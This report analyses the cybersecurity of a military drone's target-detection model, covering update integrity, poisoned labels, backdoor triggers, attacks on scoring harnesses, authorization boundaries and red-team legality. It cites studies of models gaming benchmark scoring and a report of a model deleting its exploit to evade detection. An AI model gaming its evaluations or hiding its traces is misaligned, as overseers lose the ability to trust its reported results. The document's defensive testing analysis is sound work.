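A new file can also make a loader or other support equipment report a fault that isn't there. The centre then tells maintenance crews how to work around the false fault, which can mean ignoring the warning, and asks for a correction to the equipment's software. An adversary who could forge such an instruction might get crews to ignore a genuine warning. The working group should therefore map the instructions that accompany an update as well as the file and the device.

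For Dunlin, the loader is the ground station and its cable. If the drone checks the signature on each update, a compromised station can't substitute its own weights. It could still leave version 14 in place and show the crew that version 15 had loaded. Because the Air Force has units report what they loaded, they would pass this false information up the chain of command unless the drone itself produced and signed the version report.

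Testers could try this with their own station by altering its software to report a successful installation without installing anything, giving it to a crew, and measuring how long the unit takes to notice. The station's row in Dunlin's attack surface table should also list whoever updates the station's software, since that person can change every later installation.

### Which practices suit a trained model

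A dedicated laboratory like the F-35's would also work well for Dunlin. It would need the drone's actual onboard computer, so that engineers can test the weights in the form that flies. It would also need stored footage to play through that computer, and storing the footage brings its own security problems. The F-35's experience suggests funding the laboratory early. That programme kept adding capabilities while its laboratory waited for equipment, and a similar delay would be even harder to manage with a model that changes every three months. Cyber testers should assess Dunlin's laboratory too, as they did the F-35's. However, the F-35's laboratory is on a military base, and getting permission to attack a contractor's computers in Millrace is harder.

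Controlled loaders, reports from units and a separate check on new threats also carry over to model updates, because none of them depends on what the file contains.

The emergency route is harder to copy. The Air Force lets emergency mission data skip ahead of loader tests, but always requires those tests for changes to an aircraft's operational flight program, its main software. It also doesn't treat a change to mission data alone as a modification of the aircraft, so the change doesn't need a formal proposal. It would be safer to handle model weights like the main software, because they determine how the model interprets every picture and nobody can check them by critical analysis. A programme office in a hurry would be tempted to claim the same treatment for weights as for mission data, since both arrive as a file of numbers.

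The deadlines are also too short for flight trials to rule out low miss rates. At 20 passes a day over covered launchers, testers can fly 20 passes for an emergency change and 60 for an urgent one. Even if Dunlin misses none, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above about 14% after 20 passes and about 5% after 60. A version that misses one covered launcher in 25 would have a 44% chance of completing the shorter trial without a miss and a 9% chance of completing the longer one without a miss.

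The Air Force's other responses offer a way round this. While engineers work on a file, the reprogramming centre recommends interim tactics to the affected units. If the enemy began hiding launchers under a new cover, the Army could tell analysts the same day to examine every long vehicle that Dunlin labels as a truck. The maker could also build a short list of written rules into the ground station, such as one that highlights any "truck" longer than ten metres. A reviewer could read such a rule, test it against stored footage in an afternoon and remove it once a properly tested model arrived. The rule would produce false alarms, and an intruder could edit it, but a person could understand the one-line change.

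## Can the test data and scoring software be attacked?

A laboratory testing the Dunlin drone's model would need test pictures and an evaluation harness, which is software that runs a model on test data and computes its scores. Testers rely on these scores when they compare version 15 with version 14 or examine a supplier's new release. An adversary who can alter the test pictures, their labels or the harness can therefore get a bad model approved, or a good one sent back for months of rework, without touching the model itself.

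Say the Army's test office holds 3,000 labelled pictures that the maker has never seen, with one vehicle in each. Sixty of them show missile launchers, 15 of those under canvas covers. When version 15 arrives, the harness does four things:

1. It loads the model file and the test pictures.
2. It gives the model one picture at a time and records each box and vehicle name.
3. It compares each box with the labeller's box. A common rule divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and accepts 50% or more.
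4. It counts the picture as correct if the box passes that rule and the name is right, then adds up the results.

| Problem | Could a bad model pass? | Could a good model fail? | What might expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker trains on leaked test pictures | Yes | No | A much lower score on fresh pictures |
| False or mistaken labels | Yes, if the model learned the same mistakes | Yes | An expert who labels the pictures again |
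| Missing pictures | Yes, if the hard ones are missing | Yes, if the easy ones are missing | A signed list of the set's contents |
| Altered scoring code | Yes | Yes | A second harness that gives different results |
| A model that recognizes the test | Yes | No | Trials that look like ordinary missions |

A coding mistake in the test harness can distort results as much as deliberate tampering. If the harness skipped every picture for which the model returned no box, it would leave the missed vehicles in those pictures out of the count, and a model that found only the easiest vehicles could score close to 100%.

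### Leaked pictures

Test pictures can reach the maker without anyone stealing them, because Overlook supplies footage for both training and testing. Dunlin's camera records 25 frames a second, so consecutive frames of a parked truck are almost identical. If one goes to the maker and the next goes to the test office, the maker has in effect trained on test data. The two frames have different hashes, so a search for exact copies would miss the overlap. The test office can avoid this by reserving whole flights instead of single frames.

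If a model gets 80% of unfamiliar pictures right and 99% of those it trained on, leaking half the test set into its training data raises its test score from 80% to 89.5%.

Scores leak information too. Suppose the maker submits 20 models that would each find 90% of launchers in the long run. On 60 launcher pictures, the best one would probably score around 97% by luck if the models' errors were unrelated. Models from one maker tend to make similar errors, which reduces the effect, but the test office should still limit the number of attempts.

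The measured cases of leakage here come from language models. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. The model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fixes from the projects' histories.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, reports much lower rates in past test logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Models succeeded by finding leaked solutions in at least 0.3% of logs on one set of hacking exercises and 0.1% on a version of SWE-bench. Neither rate applies to Dunlin's detector, which can't search for answers during a test. Answers would have to leak to it earlier, through the training data.

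### Wrong labels

Test labels contain many accidental errors. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used datasets (six of images, three of text and one of audio). A program flagged suspicious labels, and five people checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

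"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for a collection of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong. These figures don't cover military footage, but they do concern perception.

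Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels didn't change which models ranked highest on the two image datasets they studied further. But when they raised the share of originally mislabelled ImageNet pictures by 6%, a smaller model overtook a larger one on the corrected labels. The larger models had reproduced more of the labellers' systematic mistakes, which inflated their scores on the original labels.

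An adversary could exploit the same effect if Oxbow labelled both the maker's training pictures and the Army's test pictures. Oxbow's staff could label covered launchers as trucks in both sets. The scoring software would then mark a model that had learned this error correct on all 15 covered launchers, and a sound model wrong on all 15. The Army should therefore use different labellers from the maker's for its test pictures.

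Someone also needs to check the labels. If 3.3% of them were wrong, a perfect model would appear to make about 99 mistakes in 3,000 pictures. Reviewing only the pictures on which the model and the label disagreed would be quick, but it would miss every picture on which both were wrong in the same way. An expert who spent a minute on each picture could relabel the whole set in 50 hours.

### What 3,000 clean trials prove

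Assume now that the labels are right and version 15 makes no mistakes. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

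*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 trials the bound is about 0.1%. It is much weaker for the pictures that matter most:

| Pictures | Number in the test | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Missile launchers | 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| Launchers under covers | 15 | 0 | 18% |
| Launchers with a backdoor's trigger | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The last row follows from how the overall failure rate is made up. Let *t* be the share of pictures that contain the trigger, *a* the failure rate without it and *b* the failure rate with it. The overall rate is

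(1 − *t*) × *a* + *t* × *b*

If no test picture contains the trigger, *t* is zero and *b* drops out. The 3,000 clean trials limit *a* to about 0.1%, but *b* could still be 100%. Three million more pictures of the same kind would lower the limit on *a* but still put no limit on *b*. If the enemy painted the trigger on every launcher, Dunlin could miss all of them.

A random test set would probably miss a rare trigger too. If the trigger appeared by chance in one picture in 10,000, a random set of 3,000 pictures would have a 26% chance of including it at least once.

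The calculation also depends on nobody removing the pictures that cause failures. A version that misses all 15 covered launchers misses a quarter of the launchers in the set. If someone deletes those 15 pictures, the same version has no failures in 2,985 trials, and the upper bound on its failure rate is still about 0.1%. The deletion might look like routine cleanup, perhaps with a note that the pictures were blurred. A signed list of the set's contents would expose it, unless the person who deleted the pictures can also sign a new list.

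It is also easy to collect pictures that aren't independent. If the 3,000 pictures were frames from only 30 passes over vehicles, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and the bound would be nearer 10%.

### Flaws in the harness

Recent audits of harnesses have mostly concerned language-model agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an AI system that inspects a benchmark (a standard set of tasks with its scoring method) and tries to get full marks without doing the work. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

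An attack on SWE-bench Verified needed only a nine-line file. The harness ran its checks in the same container as the model's submitted code. The testing program automatically loaded the file, which changed every result to a pass.

A harness can also fail without an attacker. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes one that gave a perfect score to an empty submission, even though its own validity check had marked the submission invalid.

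BenchJack shows what a determined attacker can achieve, while other studies measure how often models cheat unprompted. Hamin and Edelman found that models had gamed the scoring in at least 4.8% of logs on an internal set of software vulnerabilities, by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, the figure was 0.2%. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that two 2025 models gamed the scoring in more than 30% of runs.

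Dunlin's detector has no tools and returns only boxes and names, so it can't do any of this itself. But if its file is a pickle, commands hidden in the file could edit the labels or the score when the harness loads it. Like the attack with the nine-line file, this works because the harness runs on the same computer as what it is testing.

Patching a benchmark afterwards may not be enough. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark, which stopped nearly all the original exploits. They then used BenchJack to search for new ones, and only four of the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. The benchmarks that stayed secure had strong isolation, predictable scoring and strict rules for reading the model's output. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair brought the share of exploitable tasks below 10%.

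For Dunlin, one computer could run the model without access to the labels. It would send the model's boxes in a fixed text format to a second computer, which would hold the labels and compute the score. Dunlin's attack surface table would need separate rows for the pictures, the labels, the scoring code and each computer, because different people can change each of them.

### Models that recognize a test

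An adversary can also train the model to recognize the test, without tampering with the test itself. Volkswagen did something similar with ordinary engine software: its diesel cars detected the conditions of an emissions test and ran their pollution controls fully only then. A saboteur in Millrace could train Dunlin's model to detect launchers only against the red soil of the Army's test range. This would be a backdoor in reverse, because the trigger would make the model work correctly.

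A language model may mislead its testers even if no one has sabotaged it. Wang and colleagues cite an Anthropic report of a model that deleted its exploit after using it, to evade detection. Testers therefore can't always trust the traces a model leaves, though this incident doesn't prove that the model had recognized a test.

Testers can make tests harder to recognise by flying over varied ground, mixing trials with ordinary missions and playing stored pictures through the drone's normal camera connection. However, the model's supporting code could still contain a date check that changes the model's behaviour after testing ends.

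### What official guidance asks for

The Department of Defense's operational testing manual for AI-enabled systems provides for a test set that developers and testers share, so that they evaluate the model consistently, and an independent set that developers never see. The independent set must represent real operations, include examples unlike the training data and allow for erroneous inputs. The programme manager, together with the test organizations, must establish a "trusted agent" to help develop and maintain the test sets. Since programme managers generally want their systems to pass, the cyber working group should ask who can overrule that agent.

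The same manual defines data poisoning to include manipulating test data, but the Department of War's manual for cyber testers mentions poisoning only of training and model-parameter data. A group that followed the prompts in the cyber testers' manual literally could leave the test set out of its map of the attack surface.

Under the Department of Defense's guidebook for developmental testing, testers should validate data by asking whether they are correctly labelled, free from poisoning and suited to the mission. Testers should also insist on being the authority that accredits independent test data, or approves them for a particular use. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, no official guidance explained how to comply with the Department's rules on accrediting data. In their slides on the guidebook, Jordan and Sparrow treat data poisoning and data security as issues for cybersecurity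 certification.

Scoring software gets less attention. The operational manual requires testers to automate as much as possible and to track the configuration of simulation environments. NIST says more directly that scoring functions must resist gaming by the models they assess. CAISI's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* was open for comment until 31 March 2026. The draft covers language models, but the Department's operational manual excludes generative AI, so Dunlin's testers would have to adapt the advice.

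The manual assigns further guidance on testing AI to the Department's chief digital and AI office. *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026 that office became the Super Intelligence Office and moved its public resources to a new website. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about the new office, as it did about the old one.

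### Shared sets and secret sets

The operational manual requires test data to be visible, accessible and linked as well as secure, which is hard to reconcile with withholding it. The January 2026 strategy memorandum adds pressure to share the data.

Sharing test footage would save money, as sharing training footage does, but the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access. If each person had an independent 0.5% chance of leaking the footage in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with ten people and 63% with 200. One leak could spoil the test for every programme that used the footage.

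A secret test set for each programme limits that damage, but every programme then has to pay for its own footage and labels. Fewer people see the pictures, so mistakes may last longer. The set also becomes outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and how it covers them, and somebody has to open it to add new pictures.

NIST is trying a middle course with its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. In a July road map, NIST (2026) describes a sealed environment in which it acts as a neutral third party. Data owners supply test sets that nobody else can see, and developers submit their models. The program began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tests.

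This service wouldn't suit Dunlin as it stands. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST publishes the results and protects submissions as controlled unclassified information. That protection isn't enough for the Army's secret infrared footage. A military laboratory could copy the arrangement on a classified network. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* covers work on a harder case, in which the owners can't share the data, the model or the benchmark.

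### Sealed sets, planted pictures and a second harness

Sealing a test set keeps its pictures from the model's maker, but the people who maintain the set still have access to them. The test office could require two people to approve any change, and keep the model's raw answers in storage that nobody can overwrite, so that someone else can rescore them later.

Rotating the test pictures limits the damage from a leak. If the office kept 12,000 pictures and drew a different 3,000 for each version, one stolen draw would expose only a quarter of them. But rotation also makes scores harder to compare. With 60 launchers in each draw, a model that finds 90% of launchers would usually score between about 82% and 98%. Including a fixed core of pictures in every draw would make comparisons fairer, but those pictures would be exposed most often.

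Planted check items can reveal a leak. The office could add 20 pictures with absurd labels, such as "tank" on a family car, and leave them out of the score. A model that repeats those labels has probably trained on the set. If a model that hadn't trained on the set matched each label by chance 5% of the time, it would match five or more of the 20 only about 0.3% of the time. A careful thief could defeat this check by correcting the labels before training.

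The harness needs its own checks. Wang and colleagues' 30-question checklist for benchmark designers includes trial attacks before release. For Dunlin, testers could submit a model that returns no boxes and another that calls every launcher a truck. If either gets a good score for launchers, the harness is faulty. Testers should change these checks from time to time, because an intruder who knew them could write code that scored those models correctly and falsified only version 15's score.

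A second scoring harness offers stronger protection if a separate team writes it from the scoring rules without seeing the first team's code. The teams should compare results picture by picture, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the totals. Both harnesses may still use the same flawed image library, and a false label will make both sets of scores wrong if they read the same label file. Neither harness can show that the model misses a launcher under a new cover if the test set has no picture of one.

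## Where does the official system boundary fall around a model?

The test pictures, the registry and the training computers affect how well the Dunlin drone's model works, but the official who approves the drone for use may have no authority over any of them. The Department uses a procedure called the Risk Management Framework to decide who is responsible for which computers.

The framework has seven steps. The system's owner first prepares, which includes identifying the information the system will handle, and then categorizes the system by the harm that a leak, an unauthorized change or an outage would cause. The owner next selects and then implements security controls, which are safeguards such as access rules and audit logs. An assessor checks whether the controls work. An authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is, grants an authority to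 operate, which formally permits the system to run. The owner then monitors the system for as long as it is in use.

The authorization decision covers everything inside the authorization boundary. NIST's definition excludes separately authorized systems that connect to the system being authorized. In practice, the boundary tends to follow what the official controls, because accepting a risk means little if the official can't also reduce it. The Army official responsible for Dunlin can ground the drone or have a port on the ground station closed, but can't make RoadPix, a public photo site, check its users, so signing to accept the risk from RoadPix would change nothing there.

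### The 2025 scheme for models

The Department of Defense tailoring guide of July 2025 divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which is the equipment and software that host the model and protect it. The infrastructure layer needs an authority to operate. The model doesn't get one. It goes through Assess Only, the Department's route for checking a component that has no authorization of its own. For Dunlin, the scheme would work like this:

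1. The programme office seeks an authority to operate for the drone and its ground stations. It uses the ordinary framework and the Department's security requirements for control systems, a category that includes weapons.
2. Meanwhile, the maker develops the model and collects evidence about where it came from and how it did in scans and tests.
3. Cybersecurity staff assess the model against controls chosen for it, such as integrity checks and code review.
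4. They add the results to the drone's authorization package. An assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official decides.

If the maker can't fix a serious flaw in time, the official can refuse authorization or allow the system to run with a documented justification and a plan for dealing with the flaw.

The same division applies to models on office servers and in the cloud. Small field computers are a little more complicated, because the Department may have put the computer itself through Assess Only. If Dunlin's onboard computer went through Assess Only, the model's evidence would go into the package that already contains the computer's evidence.

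The guide describes a model as an algorithm and a data set, and calls for assessment of both. RoadPix may be outside every boundary, but the photographs the maker downloaded from it are part of what Assess Only should examine, so a cyber working group has official grounds to ask for the download records.

The Department of Defense concedes that there is no standard answer to how much evidence is enough, and advises developers to ask the authorizing official what each checkpoint must establish. It also says that authorizing officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, though they should consider performance figures in their decisions. This division of responsibility could let a backdoor go unnoticed. On Dunlin it would appear as missed launchers, which a security assessor might leave to the performance testers. Those testers might see a good overall score and have no reason to suspect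 an attack. The programme office could prevent this by naming one person to state in the package what anyone did to look for hidden triggers.

### New versions under an old approval

According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization if cybersecurity staff check that it brings no unacceptable risk. They should also repeat the vulnerability and code scans. The authorizing official has the final say, and a change in the system's risk should lead to a new decision.

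Many versions could pass through this route. Shery Thomas, a Navy information technology officer, refers to a "three-year approval process" in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*. If Dunlin's authorization lasted three years and the maker retrained the model every three months, about a dozen new versions could fly under one decision. Each would have the same size and format as the last and might pass its scans, even one trained on pictures from an entirely new source.

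The programme office and the official could agree beforehand on which changes need a new review. A sensible list would include a new data source, a different labelling firm, a different starting model, and a new file format or loading program. A version trained on three more months of Overlook footage would go through the usual checks, while the first version to use RoadPix would go to the official. Poisoned clips from a familiar source wouldn't trigger a review, so the routine versions would still need proper testing.

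### Dunlin's parts on the map

The table assumes that Stockroom runs on the maker's own company servers, and that an Army official has authorized Millrace as a development environment.

| Part | Position | Who answers for its security |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, with the weights on board | Inside Dunlin's boundary | Dunlin's authorizing official |
| Towline, at the ground station | Inside Dunlin's boundary | Dunlin's authorizing official |
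| Towline, on the Army network that carries the files | Inside another boundary | The network's authorizing official |
| Overlook | Inside another boundary | The data store's authorizing official |
| Millrace | Inside another boundary | The development environment's authorizing official |
| Stockroom | Outside any Department authorization | The maker |
| Oxbow's labelling platform | Outside any Department authorization | Oxbow, under its contract with the maker |
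| RoadPix | Outside any Department authorization | The volunteers who run it |

It is doubtful that Stockroom falls outside the official boundary. The tailoring guide places systems used to develop, deploy and use models for the Department under the Risk Management Framework. Ground stations receive the versions that Stockroom marks as approved, which seems much like deployment, though the maker might argue that Stockroom is only company file storage. The case for excluding Oxbow is stronger, since it handles pictures and never touches the model.

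Millrace's cloud company may have approval from FedRAMP, the government-wide programme that certifies cloud services, but the Department of Defense accepts that approval by itself only for public information. Overlook's clips may be unclassified but not public, in which case Millrace needs the extra controls for a higher level.

Newer policy puts more emphasis on the computers that build software. DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in effect since 8 September, requires the Department's organizations to treat their automated build pipelines as critical infrastructure and to authorize, monitor and protect them. The instruction doesn't cover software developed with research and prototype funds until it moves into acquisition or operational use. If the maker trained Dunlin's first model as a prototype, pictures collected before these rules applied could still be in the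 training set.

### Agreements and inherited controls

Where a connection crosses the boundary, the two sides need an interconnection security agreement, which sets out how the systems interact and under whose authority. According to the guide, network defenders might otherwise mistake an AI system's normal activity for an attack.

The agreements can be missing even between government systems, as the Inspector General's auditors found at Advana. An agreement can also omit what matters for training. One between Overlook and Millrace might name only the ports, the encryption and the contacts for an outage. For a model, it should also require Overlook's administrators to tell the maker within a set number of days when they withdraw or correct a clip. The maker can't get such a promise from RoadPix's anonymous uploaders.

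Inherited controls are safeguards that one system provides to another. The cloud company guards the building where Millrace runs, so the maker doesn't have to hire guards or have them assessed again. Similarly, Dunlin's model can rely on the ground station's logins and logs. This saves a lot of repeated work, but people may assume they have inherited more protection than they have. The guards keep intruders away from the disks, and the logins limit who can replace the weights, but neither protects against a misleading photograph that the maker chose to download.

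Standard (2021) listed excuses that operational test agencies had heard from programme offices for skipping cyber tests: the programme inherited its cybersecurity, it already had an authority to operate, or FedRAMP should cover the testing.

Officials can also reuse each other's assessments, a practice called reciprocity. Under the September instruction, software factories produce standard, machine-readable evidence, and authorizing officials accept it instead of repeating the assessment. For AI systems, the Department of Defense wants a review of whether the evidence meets the needs of the new use. If another programme wanted Dunlin's detector to help steer a missile, the scans of the model file would still be useful. But Dunlin's official accepted the model's error rate knowing that an analyst looks at every picture, and no analyst would check the detector's output on the missile.

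### Testing beyond the boundary

The authorization boundary doesn't limit what testers may examine. According to the Department's 2025 guidebook for operational cyber testing, a test may extend to systems outside the programme's accreditation boundary, an older term for much the same boundary.

The Department of War manual for developmental testing makes a similar distinction in its list of changes that call for reassessing the risk. One item covers new or changed components within the authorization boundary, and another covers external systems, including supply chains, the development environment, software factories, interconnection agreements and all software distribution channels. Stockroom and Towline clearly fall under the second item. Oxbow does too if the group counts labelling as part of the supply chain, as it should.

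The manual also bars programmes from substituting the Risk Management Framework for cyber tests. Testing must come before every authorization decision, and the programme manager must give the authorizing official all current results.

So a tester could trace how a false label from Oxbow would affect a reconnaissance mission, even though no official will ever authorize Oxbow's platform. But the tester would need the owner's permission to attack that platform.

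The September instruction is narrower on training. It calls for continuous or periodic adversarial testing of build pipelines, code repositories and running applications, but doesn't list training data. It does require a record of significant datasets for AI that developers use to generate or test software, but that requirement doesn't clearly cover the images used to train a weapon's detector.

### Should the boundary be wider?

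The first argument for a narrow boundary is that it keeps responsibility clear. If Overlook fed ten programmes and each included the store in its own boundary, ten officials could claim authority over how its administrators work. One might order them to delete old footage while another ordered them to keep it. With a single official for Overlook, the administrators know whose orders to follow, and all ten programmes can reuse one assessment.

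Review is also faster with a narrow boundary. Suppose the aircraft and the ground station each change significantly four times a year, and one team needs two weeks to review each change. The reviews would take 16 weeks a year. Adding Overlook, Millrace, Stockroom, Oxbow's platform and the network behind Towline, at the same rate, would bring the total to 28 reviews a year, and the team would need 56 weeks to do them. New versions would wait for review while drones flew with known weaknesses.

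People who favour a wide boundary can answer that those changes affect Dunlin whether or not anyone reviews them. Those who favour a narrow one can reply that another official is already reviewing the changes to Overlook and Millrace, but no other official is doing so for Stockroom, Oxbow or RoadPix.

The photographs of covered launchers show how this can go wrong. RoadPix has no authorizing official. Millrace's official sees an approved program downloading valid image files, and Dunlin's sees a model with clean scans and good scores. The two officials could each make a reasonable decision on that evidence without anyone having looked at the photographs.

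People who work on conventional equipment worry about similar gaps. In AFCEA's *Defense Industry Welcomes Initial CSRMC Policy*, Chris Usserman of the security company Infoblox asks how the Department will secure the older support systems that plug into a fighter or a drone. Magdalena LoGrande, an engineer at Sigma Defense, points out in the same article that a system can have an authority to operate and still be insecure.

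Yet a wider boundary would do little about RoadPix. Dunlin's official would become formally responsible for the site but have no more power over it than before. The Army can control the point where the photographs enter Millrace, so it seems better to keep the boundary narrow and have the programme office name a person to answer for each outside source when its product arrives. For RoadPix, that person would check the downloaded pictures before training.

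Stockroom is different because the maker could reasonably move it onto authorized computers. An official could then order access logs, two-person approval and prompt repairs without slowing the drone's own reviews much.

### Continuous authorization and the newer construct

A fixed approval suits a system that rarely changes. Under a continuous authorization to operate, the official relies on constant monitoring rather than waiting for a periodic review. The system has to show three main competencies, including continuous monitoring and active cyber defence. When the tailoring guide came out, the Department had criteria for software pipelines but was still developing them for AI systems.

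It isn't obvious what those criteria should measure. Monitoring software can detect within minutes that a server lacks a patch or that someone changed a file. It wouldn't detect a backdoor in a newly trained version of the model this way, because the maker was supposed to change the weights. A continuous authorization for Dunlin would therefore need evidence about each version's data and test results, as well as evidence that the network is healthy.

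The Department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct on 24 September 2025 (DoW, *Department of War Announces New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, 2025). Continuous monitoring is a main theme of the construct, which has five phases and ten principles, including automation, inherited controls and reciprocity.

Much of the old framework survives inside it. A graphic from the Department's chief information officer, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, sets the phases beside the seven familiar steps:

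| Phase of the construct | Steps of the Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|
| Design | Prepare, categorize, select |
| Build | Implement |
| Test | Assess |
| Onboard | Authorize |
| Operations | Monitor |

Even the training principle in DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* concerns people who practise the Risk Management Framework.

At first the construct consisted of a two-page outline and the graphic. AFCEA reported in late 2025 that a government shutdown had delayed the implementation plan and the funding, and LoGrande wondered whether only the name had changed. As of July 2026, the DoW CIO's public policy library still listed the Risk Management Framework instruction, the AI tailoring guide and the continuous authorization documents, but no instruction for the construct. Some memorandums there require a Department access card, so an unpublished plan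 may exist.

Later rules still rely on the older Risk Management Framework. Systems get their authorizations through it under the February 2026 cyber testing manual, and software evidence goes into Assess Only under the September DoW instruction. A working group mapping Dunlin should therefore use that framework's boundaries, regardless of the phase names on the programme's slides.

### Controls for AI and the 2026 act

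In August 2025, NIST published a concept paper proposing overlays for AI systems. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. The proposed overlays included one for organizations that use and further train predictive models, such as Dunlin's maker, and another for AI developers. The Department draws its controls from the same catalogue, so its assessors could adopt such an overlay without learning a new scheme. The overlay would give them a better list of things to check, but it wouldn't determine whose boundary Stockroom belongs in.

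Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025, gave the Department 180 days to produce a policy on AI cybersecurity and governance. The policy must cover tampering, model extraction, supply chain attacks and attacks through serialized models.

Section 1513 matters more for the boundary. It calls for a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the Department acquires, including model weights and the data and software used in development, and it lists data poisoning as a supply chain risk. An authority to operate covers the computers that host a model, whereas this framework would apply to the model and its development. It could therefore set requirements for Stockroom and Oxbow without changing Dunlin's boundary.

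The section 1512 policy was due in June 2026. A month later, the DoW CIO library listed no such policy, and the September instruction still relied on the 2025 tailoring guide for AI security requirements.

Under the act, the section 1513 framework was meant to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which contractors show that they protect the Department's information. In July 2026 the Department suspended its plan to require certification by outside assessors under that scheme and began a 60-day review (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*), but contractors still have to assess themselves.

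For Oxbow, this could mean that nobody outside the company checks its platform. A certificate would have helped only partly, because the scheme mainly protects secrecy, and a platform that keeps footage secret can still return false labels. The Army can use contracts to ask for more, such as each labeller's votes and the platform's access logs. But Oxbow is the maker's subcontractor, so the Army would have to write those terms into the maker's contract and require the maker to pass them on to Oxbow.

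## Which parts may government red teams attack?

A red team (a team authorized to attack a system as an adversary would) needs permission to break into Oxbow's labelling platform, and might be committing a crime without it. A contract that gives the Army Oxbow's access logs doesn't grant that permission. For the Dunlin drone, permission could come from the laws that require weapons testing, the Department's red team policy, the consent of whoever owns the computers, or the terms of a contract.

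### The duty to test

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, contains the main testing laws. Section 139 creates the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and gives the Director access to the Department of War's own records and data. Section 4171 bars a major weapons programme from full production until operational testing is complete. Section 4172 requires realistic tests of whether a weapon survives attack, and under the Department's manual, cyber testers supply data for those tests.

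These laws set out what the Department must do before it buys a weapon, but they don't give testers a right to enter a supplier's network. If Dunlin's maker kept testers out of Stockroom, the Director could report that the test was inadequate, and the Army could refuse to buy the drone. That pressure would probably persuade most makers to let testers in, but the testers would have to stay out until Dunlin's maker agreed. The Fourth Amendment's limits on government searches also protect business premises, and none of the three sections creates a power to inspect contractors.

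The duty might not apply to Dunlin, because section 4171 mainly covers major programmes and Dunlin is a small drone. GAO, Congress's audit office, reports that staff in the Director's office fear the services could use a quicker acquisition route to avoid certain required tests. In May 2025 the Secretary ordered the office to drop functions the law doesn't require and cut its workforce.

### What red team policy authorizes

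The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (DoDI 8585.01, 2024) requires a red team to get two approvals before it works across the Department's networks. NSA certifies that the team can imitate an adversary with little risk to those networks, and US Cyber Command then accredits it. A 2013 manual from the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also covers certification, but DoDI 8585.01 prevails where the two conflict.

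Even with both approvals, the team needs authorization for each event from the officials responsible for the systems it will enter. Cyber Command must explicitly authorize any work by one component's team on another component's part of the network.

The instruction also distinguishes two kinds of red team. One tests systems the Department is buying and can work openly with the programme office. The other attacks live networks while only a few "trusted agents" know about it. Attacking a spare Dunlin ground station in a laboratory would fit the first role. Attacking Overlook while other programmes were using it would fit the second, and would need more coordination so that defenders could tell the attack from a real intrusion.

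All of this concerns the Department's own networks. Accreditation gives a red team no additional right of entry at Oxbow. On a closed test range, however, the Department of War manual lets developmental testers work without an accredited red team or an authority to operate.

The login notice on Department systems doesn't extend the permission much. According to the notice on the DoD Cyber Exchange website, users consent to monitoring for purposes that include penetration testing, and their consent covers any device they attach. If one of the maker's engineers plugged a laptop into an Army network, the notice would apply to the laptop while it was connected, but not to the office network the engineer plugged it into the next day.

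### Computer misuse law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, is the main legal limit on attacking a company's computers. Its offences include obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access, and deliberately damaging a computer. The Act covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Doyle notes in *Cybercrime*, a report for Congress, that victims can also sue.

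Commercial penetration testers avoid these offences by getting the owner's consent, usually in writing. The person who signs must be entitled to give that consent, and the testers must stay within its limits.

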